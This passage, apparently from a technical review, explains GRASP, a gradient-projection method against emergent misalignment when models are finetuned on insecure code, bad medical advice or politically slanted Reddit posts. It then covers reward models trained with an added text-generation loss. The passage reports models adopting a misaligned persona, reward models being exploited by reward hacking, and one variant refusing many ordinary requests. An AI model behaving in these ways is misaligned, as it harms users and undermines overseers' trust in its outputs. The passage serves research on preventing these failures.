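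A weight matrix W maps the input of a layer to its output. Let v be the direction through which the layer reads the persona from its input and u the direction through which it writes the persona to its output, both of length 1. The number uᵀWv then measures how strongly W connects the two. GRASP requires this number to keep its pretrained value. It enforces the constraint by removing one component from each gradient g before the update:

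g ← g − (uᵀgv) · uvᵀ.

Suppose that uᵀWv is 0.3 in the original model and ordinary finetuning would raise it to 2. GRASP keeps it at 0.3, while ablating v from the layer's input has the same effect during training as setting it to 0. GRASP allows all other changes to W, whereas L2-SP restrains every weight. GRASP also prevents W from strengthening u in response to v, which SAE-FT allows if u was already active.

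The method finds u and v without labels in three steps:

1. Finetune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way and record the change ΔW in each matrix.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of ΔW, which writes it as a sum of simple patterns of the form σuvᵀ, and keep u and v from the largest one.
3. Discard the finetuned weights and train again from the original model, this time with the constraint.

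The largest pattern should be the persona because the persona is the same in every example, so its contributions to ΔW add up. The task's contributions are more varied. Some examples teach a database flaw, others a hard-coded password, and these push the weights in different directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, for a large dataset, the overlap between the pattern they find and the true one is at least

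1 − 2‖μ_T‖ / (ᾱ√r),

where ᾱ is the average size of the persona's gradient, ‖μ_T‖ the size of the task's average gradient, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads evenly. If the persona's gradient is five times as large as the task's and r is 16, the overlap is at least 0.9. If the two are equally large and the task has only one direction, the formula gives −1 and guarantees nothing.

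The method's assumptions fit insecure code better than they would fit Waterbirds, where telling the two classes of bird apart may depend on one dominant direction. In that case, the method would prevent the model from learning the task. Without labels, the method does not show whether the largest pattern is the persona or the task, so the researchers advise inspecting that pattern.

### Results for gradient projection

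The main test used a 32-billion-parameter coding model finetuned on insecure code. Task performance is the share of new programming requests that the model answered with vulnerable code. The original model did so for 39.9% of them. Misalignment has two columns, one including incoherent answers and one excluding them.

| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task performance |
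|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Projection with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Projection with a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With GRASP, the model gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, though the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. The labelled direction, which came from comparing the activations of misaligned and aligned answers, stopped working in the second epoch, when the model apparently began expressing the persona in another way. GRASP remained effective.

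GRASP's lead over CAFT is less certain. After two epochs, GRASP's task performance lies between the two CAFT results, and it is clearly ahead only after the third. The CAFT figures seem to come from Casademunt and colleagues' own experiments, in which the training may have differed. GRASP also requires finetuning the model twice.

The other two tests used a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. When the model was trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction during training lowered the rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed the style of the medical data as closely as after ordinary finetuning. Removing the direction only when the model answers lowered the rate to 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of 800 requests and followed the medical style much less closely.

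The dataset in the last test most resembles an ordinary one with an accidental bias. The researchers finetuned the model on financial discussions from Reddit, 70% of them with a right-wing slant, and then measured the slant of its texts on topics such as healthcare and gun control, on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The score rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary finetuning and to 0.397 with GRASP, which prevented more than half of the increase.

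Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report that GRASP raised the score for the answers' financial content from 0.77 to 0.99 on a five-point scale. However, the model scored 1.69 before finetuning. Every version finetuned on Reddit posts gave worse advice than the original, so this test does not show that GRASP can remove a bias while the model learns something useful.

These experiments are small by current standards. The published tests of the KL penalty and gradient projection described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, all from the Qwen2.5 family, which dates from 2024. Dubiński and colleagues used larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, but studied other defences.

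### Reward models that still generate text

A reward model shows the problem from another side, because its finetuning replaces the task of writing text with that of scoring it. Developers usually attach a new head with random weights to a language model. Kumar and colleagues' analysis of feature distortion suggests that such a head will damage the pretrained features, and Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the original head as well. Both heads use the same features, and training minimises

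(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text.

The first term is the usual loss for reward models, −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where r is the score, x is the prompt, y_c is the answer people preferred, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. In the simplest version, the second term trains the original head to give the preferred answer a high probability. The features may change, but the head must still be able to generate text from them. The method needs no additional data or second model.

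Yang, Ding and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on either 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons between answers. They measured how often its choice matched people's on new comparisons from the same source and on two collections with unfamiliar prompts, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Method | 400,000 comparisons: same source / HHH / MT-Bench | 40,000 comparisons: same source / HHH / MT-Bench |
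|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 63.8% / 66.4% / 69.5% | 63.9% / 68.6% / 68.2% |
| Ordinary reward model | 72.1% / 73.4% / 71.2% | 68.8% / 70.3% / 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8% / 76.8% / 73.7% | 69.9% / 72.2% / 71.1% |
| With text-generation loss | 73.2% / 79.8% / 73.4% | 71.5% / 78.7% / 73.0% |

The second loss helped most on unfamiliar prompts and when data were scarce. With 40,000 training comparisons, it added 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.7 points on data from the original source. Freezing the features gave the lowest accuracy in every case, so the pretrained features had to change for this task. On RewardBench, a broader test, the second loss raised the score of a 7B model trained on 40,000 comparisons from 68.2% to 78.3%. The largest model tested, with 8B parameters, improved from 84.7% to 87.0% when trained on a larger dataset.

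They also tested for reward hacking by using the reward models to choose the best of up to 405 answers and a stronger reward model to judge the choices. With the ordinary 7B reward model, judged quality stopped improving or fell as the number of answers grew, even though the model's own scores kept rising. With the text-generation loss, judged quality rose along with the reward model's scores.

Yang, Ding and colleagues suggest that their loss keeps a reward model from relying on spurious features, but none of these tests isolates a spurious feature. The method did well when they flipped a quarter of the preferences at random, but random errors don't favour any particular property of an answer, as a preference for length would. If the preferences did favour length, the text-generation loss would train the model on the same long answers as the reward head, because it also uses the preferred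 answers.
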